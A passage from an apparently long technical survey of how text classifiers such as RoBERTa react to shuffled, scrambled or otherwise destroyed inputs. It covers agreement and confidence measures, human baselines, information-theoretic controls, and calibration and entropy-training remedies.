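| QQP | 83.2% | 86.9% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 96.5% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 97.8% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 94.3% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

About 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same after the text was shuffled, and confidence fell by an average of two percentage points. Pham and colleagues calculate that at least 65% of the correct labels in these tasks can be predicted from shuffled text, compared with about half by random guessing.

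Because the sets were balanced, the overall figures also limit how often the classifiers could have rejected a shuffled sentence by switching to the negative label. Even if the QQP classifiers kept every "not duplicate" label, they must have kept at least 66% of the "duplicate" labels for the overall figure to reach 83.2%. By the same reasoning, the QNLI classifiers kept at least 79% of their positive labels.

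Swapping two nouns is a different kind of test because it usually keeps the grammar intact but changes the meaning. For example, one question became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The new sentence can have its own correct label. A film review is usually as favourable after the swap, so the 97.8% for SST-2 is not a concern. The 86.9% for QQP is more worrying, because swapping two nouns often turns a question into a different one.

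Pham and colleagues also tested models that rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, using the STS-B dataset. Shuffling one sentence in each pair lowered the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings only from 0.897 to 0.878. The distribution of scores also hardly changed, so the models still rated many pairs as similar. Correlation alone could not show this, because it depends on how the pairs rank and could stay high even if all the scores fell.

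In the same shuffling test, RoBERTa-large kept a share within two percentage points of RoBERTa-base's on four of the five tasks. On RTE, it kept 73.9%, compared with 80.8% for RoBERTa-base, but the RoBERTa-base set had only 144 examples, so this is weak evidence that size helps.

### One hundred scrambled versions of each pair

Sinha and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and compared the predictions for the 100 scrambled versions of each pair with the intact pair's correct label. Because they excluded short sentences, they used 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in the main MNLI validation set.

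They call their measures Permutation Acceptance. Let aᵢ be the share of the 100 versions of pair i that receive the correct label. For n pairs and a threshold x,

$$\Omega_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i > x\right]$$

Ω_max is the share of pairs for which the model labels at least one scrambled version correctly, and Ω_rand is the share for which it labels more than a third of them correctly. Pᶜ is the average of aᵢ over the pairs that the model labelled correctly before scrambling. Pᶠ is the same average over the pairs that it originally got wrong but labelled correctly in at least one scrambled version.

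The table compares RoBERTa-large, which was 90.6% accurate on intact pairs, with three imaginary classifiers. Two of these match that accuracy, but one ignores word order and the other labels every scrambled pair "neutral".

| Classifier | Ω_max | Ω_rand | Pᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Guesses at random | almost 100% | just under 50% | 33.3% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
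| Labels every scrambled pair "neutral" | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |

The 98.7% that Sinha and colleagues highlight in their abstract is weak evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order, since a random guesser would score higher. The chance of guessing wrong on all 100 versions is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the guesser would reach 98.8% with just eleven versions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ω_max approaches 100% as the number of versions grows.

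A classifier that ignored word order completely would score 90.6%, the same as RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa scored higher because its predictions depended on word order to some extent.

Results on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, confirm that Ω_max provides little information. On the first of ANLI's three parts, RoBERTa's Ω_max was 89.7% even though its Pᶜ was 39.2%, not far above guessing.

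The 70.7% for Pᶜ is much better evidence. Testing more scrambled versions makes this average more precise but doesn't raise it, and it is more than twice what guessing would produce. It also measures nearly the same thing as agreement, because the model labeled the original pairs correctly, so a scrambled version gets the correct label only if the prediction stays the same. Gupta and colleagues found higher agreement, 81.9%, when they shuffled MNLI hypotheses for RoBERTa-large. One likely reason is that Sinha and colleagues scrambled the premise as well. When they scrambled only the hypothesis, more of the versions received the correct label.

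For pairs that RoBERTa originally got wrong, Pᶠ was 38.3%. This is slightly too high because it excludes pairs for which all 100 versions failed. Including them would bring it closer to a third.

Sinha and colleagues found similar results in Chinese. A version of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on a Chinese inference dataset had a Pᶜ of 72.6%.

The tests also included older networks without large-scale language-model pre-training. InferSent, a recurrent model, had a Pᶜ of 84.2% on MNLI, well above RoBERTa's 70.7%. This makes it doubtful that recurrent designs are generally more sensitive to word order, although the ESIM results might suggest that they are. However, InferSent classified only 65.8% of the intact pairs correctly, so its Pᶜ covers a smaller and probably easier set of pairs.

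### Low entropy on scrambled pairs

A classifier that couldn't interpret scrambled sentences might spread its probability evenly across the labels and sometimes pick the right one by chance. With 100 scrambled versions of each pair, it would have a very high Ω_max even though its outputs showed its uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues checked for this by measuring the entropy of the outputs.

RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT had low entropy on MNLI and SNLI, meaning their outputs were far from uniform. This matters more than the 98.7% figure, because making extra versions of a pair cannot make uncertain outputs confident. BART was the most confident of the three. DistilBERT, which is smaller and less accurate, was about as confident as RoBERTa-large. The older networks were less confident.

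The entropy measurements cover only the scrambled versions that received the correct label, so they don't measure how confident the models were when they chose a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues' confidence scores cover all their shuffled MNLI pairs, and RoBERTa-base gave its predicted label an average probability of 94.9% on them.

### Differences between datasets

The choice of dataset affected agreement more than the choice of model did. Pham and colleagues repeated their shuffling test on ANLI, a dataset in which annotators wrote the hypotheses to mislead existing models. RoBERTa-base kept 57.7% of its correct labels. ANLI has three labels, so the chance level is 33.3% and the corrected agreement is 0.37, compared with 0.51 for RTE and 0.79 for QNLI.

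Much newer language models show the same contrast. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measured how much of their above-chance performance remained after shuffling. Open-weight models kept 32–52% of it on MNLI but no more than 27% on any part of ANLI, and OLMo 3 scored close to or below chance on two of the three parts.

Sentences within a dataset differ too, partly because some still contain enough clues after scrambling to recover the original order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, estimated how recoverable each sentence's order was and compared these estimates with RoBERTa's predictions. On RTE, agreement was near random for the sentences whose order was hardest to recover, while on SST-2 the label almost always stayed the same.

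## Did the meaningless inputs still carry information about the label?

Chance agreement and near-uniform confidence are sensible targets only if the transformations removed every clue to the label. Gupta and colleagues say that invalid inputs are by definition "devoid of information about the label". But their definition of a destructive transformation is weaker, requiring only that no label apply to the resulting text. A film review with its words in alphabetical order may make no claim and still reveal whether the original was favourable.

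### Meaningless and uninformative

Whether a meaningless input is also uninformative is a statistical question. Let Y be the correct label of the original text and X′ the transformed text. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

$$I(Y;X') = \sum_{y,\,x'} P(y,x')\,\log_2\frac{P(y,x')}{P(y)\,P(x')}$$

The mutual information between the label Y and the transformed text X′ is zero exactly when the two are independent. In that case, the transformed text is uninformative, and someone who reads it can't predict the label any better than someone who knows only the share of each class.

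Even a single meaningless word can carry information. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) is about letter strings that follow a language's spelling patterns but have no dictionary meaning. Their form influences people's judgements in predictable ways, although large language models show little of this sensitivity.

High agreement is evidence that information remains. A deterministic classifier's label for x′ depends only on x′, so if x′ carried no information about the original prediction, the two labels would match only as often as chance allows. Most of the original predictions were also correct, so x′ usually carries information about the correct label too. For example, shuffling changed 15.2% of RoBERTa's labels on SST-2, and 6.0% of its original labels were wrong. Even if no review fell into both groups, at least 78.8% of its labels for the shuffled reviews were correct, while always giving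 the same answer would be right at most 50.9% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to mutual information, the shuffled reviews carry at least 0.25 of the label's 1 bit of information.

Some of the transformations could even add information about the label. PBSMT uses a different translation system for each label, so the label helps determine the output. Drop, Repeat and Replace rank tokens by the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the label. Which tokens they keep may therefore carry information about the label beyond what is in the tokens themselves.

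### What people made of the transformed text

Gupta and colleagues ran two tests with crowd workers. In the first, three workers judged each of 900 original sentences and 900 transformed ones, 100 for each transformation. They were told to mark a sentence invalid only if it was both unnatural and incomprehensible, and the majority vote decided the result. Workers marked 7.8% of the originals invalid, compared with 79.9% of the PBSMT sentences, 85.8% for Drop, 91.2% for Replace, between 94% and 96% for the four transformations that sort, reverse or shuffle words, and 100% for Repeat and CopyOne.

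This is good evidence that most of the transformed sentences were meaningless. About a fifth of the PBSMT sentences were not, so an ordinary label might well be right for those. But the test can't show that the sentences carried no information about the label, because nobody asked the workers to guess it.

In the second test, workers were asked for labels. They received 450 transformed examples, 50 for each transformation, and were told to reconstruct the text as well as they could. They also labelled 50 intact examples.

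| Dataset | Accuracy on intact text | Accuracy on transformed text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 77% | 35% | 33% |
| SST-2 | 83% | 49% | 50% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the transformations destroy the information that determines the label. The samples are large enough to show a big drop, but the figures combine all the transformations, which differ greatly in how much they remove. CopyOne discards a whole text, while Sort discards only the word order. People could have done fairly well on the reordered texts and badly on the rest.

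The SST-2 result is also suspiciously low. CopySort and CopyOne need a pair of texts, so only seven transformations apply to reviews. Suppose each contributed equally and people guessed at random on Drop, Repeat, Replace and PBSMT. To average 49% overall, they must have scored about 48% on the reordered reviews. It's hard to believe that people who see "thrilling", "film" and "performances" in the wrong order can't do better than chance. The workers may not have tried very hard. They earned five cents for every five sentences in the validity test, and if the pay was similar here, they had little reason to spend a minute on a scrambled review.

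Sinha and colleagues instead used two experts in natural language inference, one of them a linguist. Each labelled 200 MNLI pairs in which both sentences were scrambled. One expert got 58.1% right and the other 37.8%, with margins of error between six and seven points. The second score is compatible with guessing, but the first is far above chance. One reader who reliably beats chance is enough to show that information about the label remains, even if another fails, since the one who fails may just be bad at unscrambling sentences.

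The experts did much worse than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa labelled all 200 pairs correctly only because the researchers had chosen scrambled pairs that it got right. A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's average over all scrambled versions. When RoBERTa had labelled the intact pair correctly, it got 70.7% of the scrambled versions right, and the better expert got 64.9%, with a margin of error of about ten points. When RoBERTa had labelled the intact pair incorrectly, it got 38.3% right and the expert got 51.5%. This comparison is still rough, since the scrambled pairs that RoBERTa gets right may also be easier for people. But it gives little support to the idea that RoBERTa could detect something in these pairs that a capable person could not.

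### The words still carry the label

Sort, Reverse and Shuffle keep every word, and the words alone are often enough to predict the label. Pham and colleagues looked at reviews for which RoBERTa gave the correct label to all five shuffled versions, which made up about 65% of the SST-2 validation set. They found the most important word in each review using LIME, a method that hides words to see how much each contributes to a prediction, and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The review was always positive when that word was positive, and was negative 94.4% of the time when the word was negative. They estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the whole validation set.

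The 60% is an estimate, because the dictionary contained only about 57% of the important words. It therefore applied directly to roughly 37% of the reviews. Guessing on all the others would bring the total to about two thirds, so the estimate is plausible. But the method favours this result, because LIME picks the word that did most to produce the classifier's label, and that label was always correct in these reviews. Someone who received one random word from each review would do much worse.

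In tasks with two texts, shared words are an important clue. In a RoBERTa classifier for QNLI, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads (the parts of the model that link tokens to one another) mainly match similar words in the question and the passage. Switching off those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the classifier had got right, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. Shuffling the words in a question leaves all these matches in place.

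Gupta and colleagues' own training experiment supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned classifiers only on shuffled text and tested them on intact text. Accuracy on SST-2 was 91.97%, compared with about 94% after normal training. On MNLI, it was roughly 85%, or about 97% of the normal figure. They take this as a sign that the models do not use the right kind of evidence, or at least not the kind a person would use.

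If shuffled text had been uninformative, the classifier could have learned only how common each label was, which would have given it an accuracy of about 51% on SST-2. Because the training worked, the experiment shows that the words of a review, in any order, contain most of what a classifier needs to learn the task.

This doesn't show that the classifier ignores word order. RoBERTa was pre-trained on ordinary sentences before it received any shuffled ones. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) finds that even models trained on scrambled text can retain information about word order. It also finds that their sensitivity to order, like people's, depends on the task and on how far the words move.

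### Recovering the order from the words

In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) measured how much information a sentence's words carry without their original order. Their program starts with the words in random order, cuts the sequence into pieces and rearranges them. It keeps the new order if GPT-2, a language model, assigns it a higher probability, and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements. The researchers then gave the result to BERT classifiers trained on normal text.

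The program never uses the original word order, so any accuracy it restores must come from the words themselves and GPT-2's general knowledge of English. The last column below shows how much of the classifier's advantage over always predicting the most common label remained after recovery.

| Task | Intact | Random order | Recovered order | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 91% |
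| MRPC | 83.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 83% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 86% |

Whitammer and colleagues report that the words alone explain at least 94% to 97% of the accuracy on these kinds of tasks. Those percentages are a little inflated because they include the accuracy that always giving the same answer would achieve, but the corrected values are still high.

This makes chance agreement a strange target for reordered text. The recovery system labelled 83.7% of the intact MNLI examples and 79.4% of the reordered ones correctly, so it must have given the same label both times for at least 63% of the examples. That is nearly double the 33% that Gupta and colleagues recommend. For SST-2, the minimum is 78%, against a target of 50%. A classifier could reach these targets only by ignoring evidence it could use. The classifiers in the table used too little of that evidence, since they did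 worse on randomly ordered words than on the same words in the order the program worked out.

Chance agreement is a reasonable target only for sentences whose words don't settle the label. Whitammer and colleagues cite "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", whose words can also form a sentence in which the cat chases the mouse. Their program sometimes chose the wrong sentence, as when it turned a statement that an essay by Mao Zedong furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into a fluent statement that Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's thesis. In an inference task, such an error could reverse the label.

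Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy attribute the overall pattern to redundancy, since word order often repeats information from other clues in the sentence. How much word order adds also depends on the task, because choosing one exact word from a large vocabulary takes much more information than choosing between "positive" and "negative". In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), two multilingual models had to fill in missing words, and fully scrambling the sentences reduced their accuracy to near zero in every language tested.

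Gupta and colleagues could reply that a classifier that relies on words alone will fail when their order matters. That concern is fair, but high agreement on shuffled text can't confirm it. A better test reorders the words so that the correct label changes, for example by swapping "mouse" and "cat", and checks whether the prediction changes too.

### What the words cannot justify

The classifiers' confidence was too high even if we count the original label as correct. Shuffling changed RoBERTa's label on 15.2% of SST-2 reviews. RoBERTa had misclassified only 6.0% of the original reviews, so at most 6.0% can have changed from wrong to right. At least 9.2% therefore changed from right to wrong, which limits its accuracy on shuffled reviews to 90.8%. Its average confidence on them was 99.2%. For Replace, the same calculation gives a maximum accuracy of 84.1%, and average confidence was again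 99.2%.

If the transformed reviews had no correct label, confidence of 99% would be even harder to justify. The gap between confidence and accuracy is less clear on MNLI, where confidence on shuffled pairs was 94.9% and accuracy could have been as high as 92.1%.

Some labels given after Replace also seem to have no support in the remaining words. Replace turned the review "old-form moviemaking at its best" into "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add". RoBERTa still labelled it positive with a probability of 99.98%, the same as before, even though "best" was gone. The fragment "moviem" shows only that the text is about films.

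The CopyOne results on paraphrase detection are the most damaging. RoBERTa classified nearly every pair as a duplicate or a paraphrase based on one copied token, with an average confidence of 99.9% on QQP and 99.8% on MRPC. CopyOne is less conclusive on the inference datasets, because some readers might accept "entailment" when the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis is just the word "dog".

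### Scrambled text and newer models

Large language models can often recover the original from text that looks unreadable. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, so that one about the golfer Jon Rahm began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences between the scrambled sentences and the originals. Other models did much worse when the first and last letters of each word also moved.

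Cao and colleagues also had the models answer questions about scrambled passages. To find out how often a model could answer without the passage, they replaced its letters with random ones. They then calculated

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where each A is an accuracy. GPT-4 retained 87.8%. The random letters matter here because they give a measured floor, whereas 1/N is only an assumed one.

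A model can even learn a task from text that few people could read. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, trained three small BERT models on Wikipedia. The first was trained on normal text, the second on words with their inner letters in alphabetical order, and the third on text in which longer words had all their letters in alphabetical order, so that "trust" became "rsttu". Their average GLUE scores were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, while the third did not improve.

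Sorting the letters in each word works much like a different spelling system. The result is meaningless to most readers at first sight, but it has lost very little information. Of nearly 1.1 million distinct words in a large collection of British English, only 1.3% became identical to another word when all their letters were sorted. Context usually resolved these cases. Given an intact sentence with one word missing, BERT chose correctly between words such as "three" and "there" 97% of the time.

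Language models can find it easier to recover the meaning of scrambled text than its exact order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 fixed expressions of four characters or syllables in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has only one conventional order, whereas a jumbled English sentence may have several valid solutions. Twelve models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions without step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with reasoning, restoring 62%. Picking one of the 23 other orders at random would succeed about 4% of the time. The models often explained the meaning correctly even when they got the order wrong. They averaged 5.7% on Korean, whose syllables reveal less on their own than Chinese characters do. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

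*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of shuffled and random words. Three language models wrote out their reasoning on a set of problems. The researchers then altered the reasoning, gave it back to the model that wrote it and made that model answer at once. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they forced an immediate answer by adding the words "Thus, the answer is". Without such a restriction, a model could ignore the altered text and solve the problem from scratch, as DeepSeek did for 46% of the AIME problems when it received no reasoning at all.

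In one version, the researchers shuffled all the words. In another, they replaced them with random words drawn according to the reasoning's word frequencies. These frequencies presumably came from many problems combined, since words drawn from a single solution would usually include its answer. AIME has competition mathematics problems, GPQA has multiple-choice science questions, and CodeElo has programming problems. The last column shows the result of Cao and colleagues' formula, with random words as the floor.

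| Benchmark | Model | Intact | Shuffled words | Random words | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 67% |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 2.7% | 101% |
| GPQA-Diamond | OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1% | 48.0% | 22.2% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 52% |
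| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 69.7% | 47.5% | 71% |
| CodeElo | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9% | 0.3% | 14.8% | −35% |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3% | 31.1% | 21.3% | 34% |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5% | 27.2% | 20.6% | 15% |

On the mathematics problems, accuracy was between 62% and 90% with shuffled reasoning and between 0% and 3% with random words. Only the shuffled version still contained the solution, though a reader might find both equally incomprehensible.

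This is partly because the answer was usually somewhere in the text. When the researchers hid every occurrence of the correct answer in otherwise intact reasoning, GPT-OSS dropped from 91.3% to 73.3%. These models were therefore partly searching for a number, which is a different task from judging whether one sentence follows from another. The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. A program depends on the order of its parts, and on CodeElo, OLMo did worse with shuffled words than with random ones.

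### Three useful controls

The simplest control for a text classifier is to replace words at random. Unlike Replace, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to keep, this control should replace every word of the altered text. The new words should come from the whole dataset, in proportion to how common they are. Agreement on these inputs should then be close to the chance level calculated from the label shares. If it is clearly higher, some other clue to the label remains, such as the length of the text or, in a pair, the unaltered text. Results for Shuffle or Drop are much easier to interpret when compared with this control.

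A second control estimates how much a classifier could learn from the words alone. One such estimate is a bag-of-words classifier's accuracy on the original labels. Its agreement isn't a useful reference, because it is always 100% on reordered text. A very simple word-counting model would give too low an estimate, however, because it can't work out a likely order as Whitammer and colleagues' program did. A strong model trained and tested on shuffled text would be a better reference.

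*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) expresses such a comparison in bits. Choose a family of models, V, such as BERT with all its possible settings. Train one model on the transformed inputs and another on empty inputs, and compare their average log loss on new examples:

$$I_V(X' \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X')$$

The first term on the right is the lowest loss the family can achieve without any text, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with the transformed text. The difference is the information this kind of model can use, which may be less than the full mutual information. The paper considers shuffled SNLI pairs, among other inputs. Its estimates for individual SNLI examples were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90 between BERT models fine-tuned from different random seeds.

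The reference model also provides a target for confidence. If it labels 82% of shuffled reviews correctly, an average confidence of 0.99 is too high for another classifier with the same accuracy, and 0.50 is too low.

The third control is a human ceiling, the best score capable readers can get on the same inputs. Researchers would need to report it separately for each transformation, and they shouldn't select examples according to what the classifier got right. The readers would need time and a reason to try, and the best reader's score matters more than the average. The 20-point gap between Sinha and colleagues' two experts shows how much the result can depend on who takes the test. The samples would also need to be larger. With 50 examples for each transformation, as in Gupta and colleagues' test, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about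 5 for 400 examples.

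## Can calibration or training bring a classifier to the expected values?

The classifiers of 2020 and 2021 kept most of their labels on damaged text and were more confident than the remaining evidence justified. Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right, left agreement almost unchanged. Training on damaged text can bring both agreement and confidence close to their expected values, but mainly for the kinds of damage in the training data.

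### What calibration measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with an example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In general, if ŷ is the predicted label, y the correct one and p̂ the confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

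Few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into M bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. They compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 100 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.082.

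RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI was 0.11, which is also the gap between its average confidence (98.27%) and its accuracy (87.31%). The two can be equal only if the gaps in all the confidence bins have the same sign, so RoBERTa was overconfident at practically every confidence level.

Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. To check whether this late overfitting explained their results with input reduction, Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on versions of their SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions behaved much the same, so stopping the training sooner would not have helped.

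Good calibration on valid inputs doesn't guarantee anything about how a classifier behaves on destroyed ones, because every term in the formula comes from the test set. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on MNLI and still label every row of punctuation "entailment" with a probability of 0.99. Adding rows of punctuation to the test set wouldn't help, because the formula depends on whether each prediction was correct, and these inputs have no correct label.

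One way around this is to score the prediction against the label of the original text. By this measure, RoBERTa's confidence on shuffled SST-2 reviews exceeded its accuracy by at least 8 points, compared with 6 on intact reviews. Another way is to count every prediction on a destroyed input as wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, using images from outside a classifier's known classes. The right confidence on such an image would be 0, but the highest softmax probability across N classes can't go below 1/N. They therefore also tried rescaling each confidence p to (p − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N), which turns 1/N into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged.

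### Three calibration methods on MNLI

Gupta and colleagues tested three standard methods. Label smoothing mixes each correct label with the uniform distribution. With their weight of 0.1 and three labels, the classifier learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.933 instead of 1. Focal loss multiplies the usual log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label. They used γ = 2, so an example with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, and further certainty reduces the loss very little.

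The third method, temperature scaling, leaves the trained classifier alone. It divides every score by a constant T before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose T to minimise the log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. Gupta and colleagues arrived at 3.21. With that value, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, instead of the usual 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

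The last three columns show average agreement in per cent. The word-order average includes CopySort.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Word order | Gradient | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31% | 0.11 | 82.35 | 60.65 | 57.02 |
| Label smoothing | 86.89% | 0.06 | 81.85 | 59.51 | 56.30 |
| Focal loss | 86.98% | 0.05 | 80.39 | 60.32 | 56.49 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.31% | 0.09 | 81.49 | 59.18 | 57.04 |

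Label smoothing and focal loss roughly halved the calibration error, but agreement fell by at most two points. This is unsurprising, because both methods train only on valid text.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration even on valid text. On SST-2 it raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.24. Most of the 0.24 must be underconfidence, because the classifier was right 94% of the time and overconfidence could account for at most 0.06. The paper gives a single temperature, so the researchers may have used the MNLI value on SST-2, where it didn't fit.

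### Why temperature scaling cannot change agreement

Temperature scaling divides every label's score by the same positive number, which preserves the order of the scores. Softmax also preserves the order, so the predicted label is the same at every temperature. This holds for both valid and destroyed inputs, so temperature scaling cannot change agreement.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that among linear methods, which multiply the scores by a matrix and add constants, only temperature scaling never changes a predicted label. They also show that raising the temperature always increases the entropy, unless the scores are all tied.

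The differences of up to 1.5 points in the table must have some other cause. The four scores that Gupta and colleagues report for the uncalibrated classifier average 81.48, but its printed word-order figure is 82.35. The figure for temperature scaling is 81.49, so this gap looks like an error in averaging. Shuffle and Replace also involve random choices, which would differ if the researchers generated new inputs. The PBSMT difference amounts to about two of MNLI's 9,815 pairs.

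These accidental differences also show that the other rows mean little. Label smoothing never changed agreement by more than 1.2 points, which is less than the change reported for a method that has no effect. Only focal loss on reordered text produced a larger change than that method, at two points.

Temperature scaling lowers confidence on valid inputs as well as destroyed ones. RoBERTa gave "entailment" 0.99 for the intact MNLI hypothesis about reviewing history and 0.97 for the same hypothesis with its words in alphabetical order. If the other two labels split the remainder evenly, a temperature of 3.21 turns these into 0.72 and 0.65. A company that reviewed predictions below 0.9 would then review both. With a temperature of 1,000, both would be within a quarter of a percentage point of 1/3. The classifier would meet the confidence target on every destroyed input and keep its accuracy,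 but its probabilities would be useless, because low confidence on destroyed text helps only if confidence on valid text stays higher.

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) addresses this weakness by predicting a separate temperature for each input. This method could in principle lower confidence only on damaged text. It couldn't change agreement, because any positive temperature keeps the labels in the same order.

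### Training the classifier to be uncertain

A more direct remedy is to add destroyed inputs to the training data and reward uncertainty on them. If D is the set of valid examples and D′ the set of destroyed ones, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{x'\in D'} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

Here H is the entropy of the output and λ sets its weight. The first term is the usual log loss. The second has a minus sign so that higher entropy, which is the goal, lowers the loss. For example, an output of 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015 has an entropy of 0.16, and a uniform output has an entropy of 1.10. With λ = 0.1, moving from the first output to the second lowers the loss by 0.094.

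Gupta and colleagues print a formula that adds the entropy term, so minimising it would make the classifier *more* certain on destroyed inputs. Their results show the opposite, so the mistake is presumably only in the paper. Sinha and colleagues print a formula with both signs reversed. Minimising it would also train the model to get valid pairs wrong, but changing "minimise" to "maximise" corrects it. Feng and colleagues, who used the method first, have the signs right.

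Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all their training examples, fine-tuned each model to be uncertain about the resulting fragments, and then ran input reduction again on the validation examples. Human accuracy is the share of answers that crowd workers got right from the fragments alone (the F1 score for SQuAD and the average over the three labels for SNLI).

| Task | Model accuracy on full inputs | Words left after reduction | Human accuracy on fragments |
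|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

Before this training, input reduction left only "did" from the question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on. Afterwards it left "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence in the answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. This is a fairly demanding test, because the second round of input reduction searches for fragments that leave the retrained model's prediction unchanged. But the improvement on SNLI is small. The model still kept its label when the hypothesis had about two words left, and people were little better at choosing the label from those words than before.

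The choice of training fragments mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned on inputs they had randomly shortened to the same lengths, the reduced inputs did not improve.

Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples, applied all nine transformations to each and continued training RoBERTa with λ = 0.1. Agreement fell to an average of about 35%, and confidence also dropped sharply. Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs fell from 87.31% to 86.11%. Gupta and colleagues do not state which datasets the 35% average covers. An agreement of 35% is close to chance for three labels, but on a two-label dataset it would suggest a strong shift towards one label. On MRPC, for example, a classifier that answered "not a paraphrase" every time would score about 32%.

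Sinha and colleagues' training used only one scrambled version of each MNLI pair, but it cut the share of pairs with at least one of 100 scrambled versions labelled correctly from 98.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The effect carried over to scrambled pairs from SNLI and ANLI, which were not in the training data. Accuracy on intact ANLI pairs was less stable, changing by between −2.5 and +1.4 points.

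Such a low share means that nearly all versions of a pair now get the same label. If the model gives the 100 versions of a pair s different labels on average, unrelated to the correct one, and the three labels are equally common, then at least one version will be correct for s/3 of the pairs. A share of 32.8% therefore means that s is about 1, the lowest possible value. The model probably also gives every pair the same label, which would happen if its output were nearly uniform, with slightly more probability on the same label each time.

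Entropy training succeeds by the standard of chance agreement, but it also teaches a classifier to discard any evidence of the original label that remains in the shuffled words. A company with jumbled customer reviews might want to use that evidence.

### A threshold or an "invalid" label

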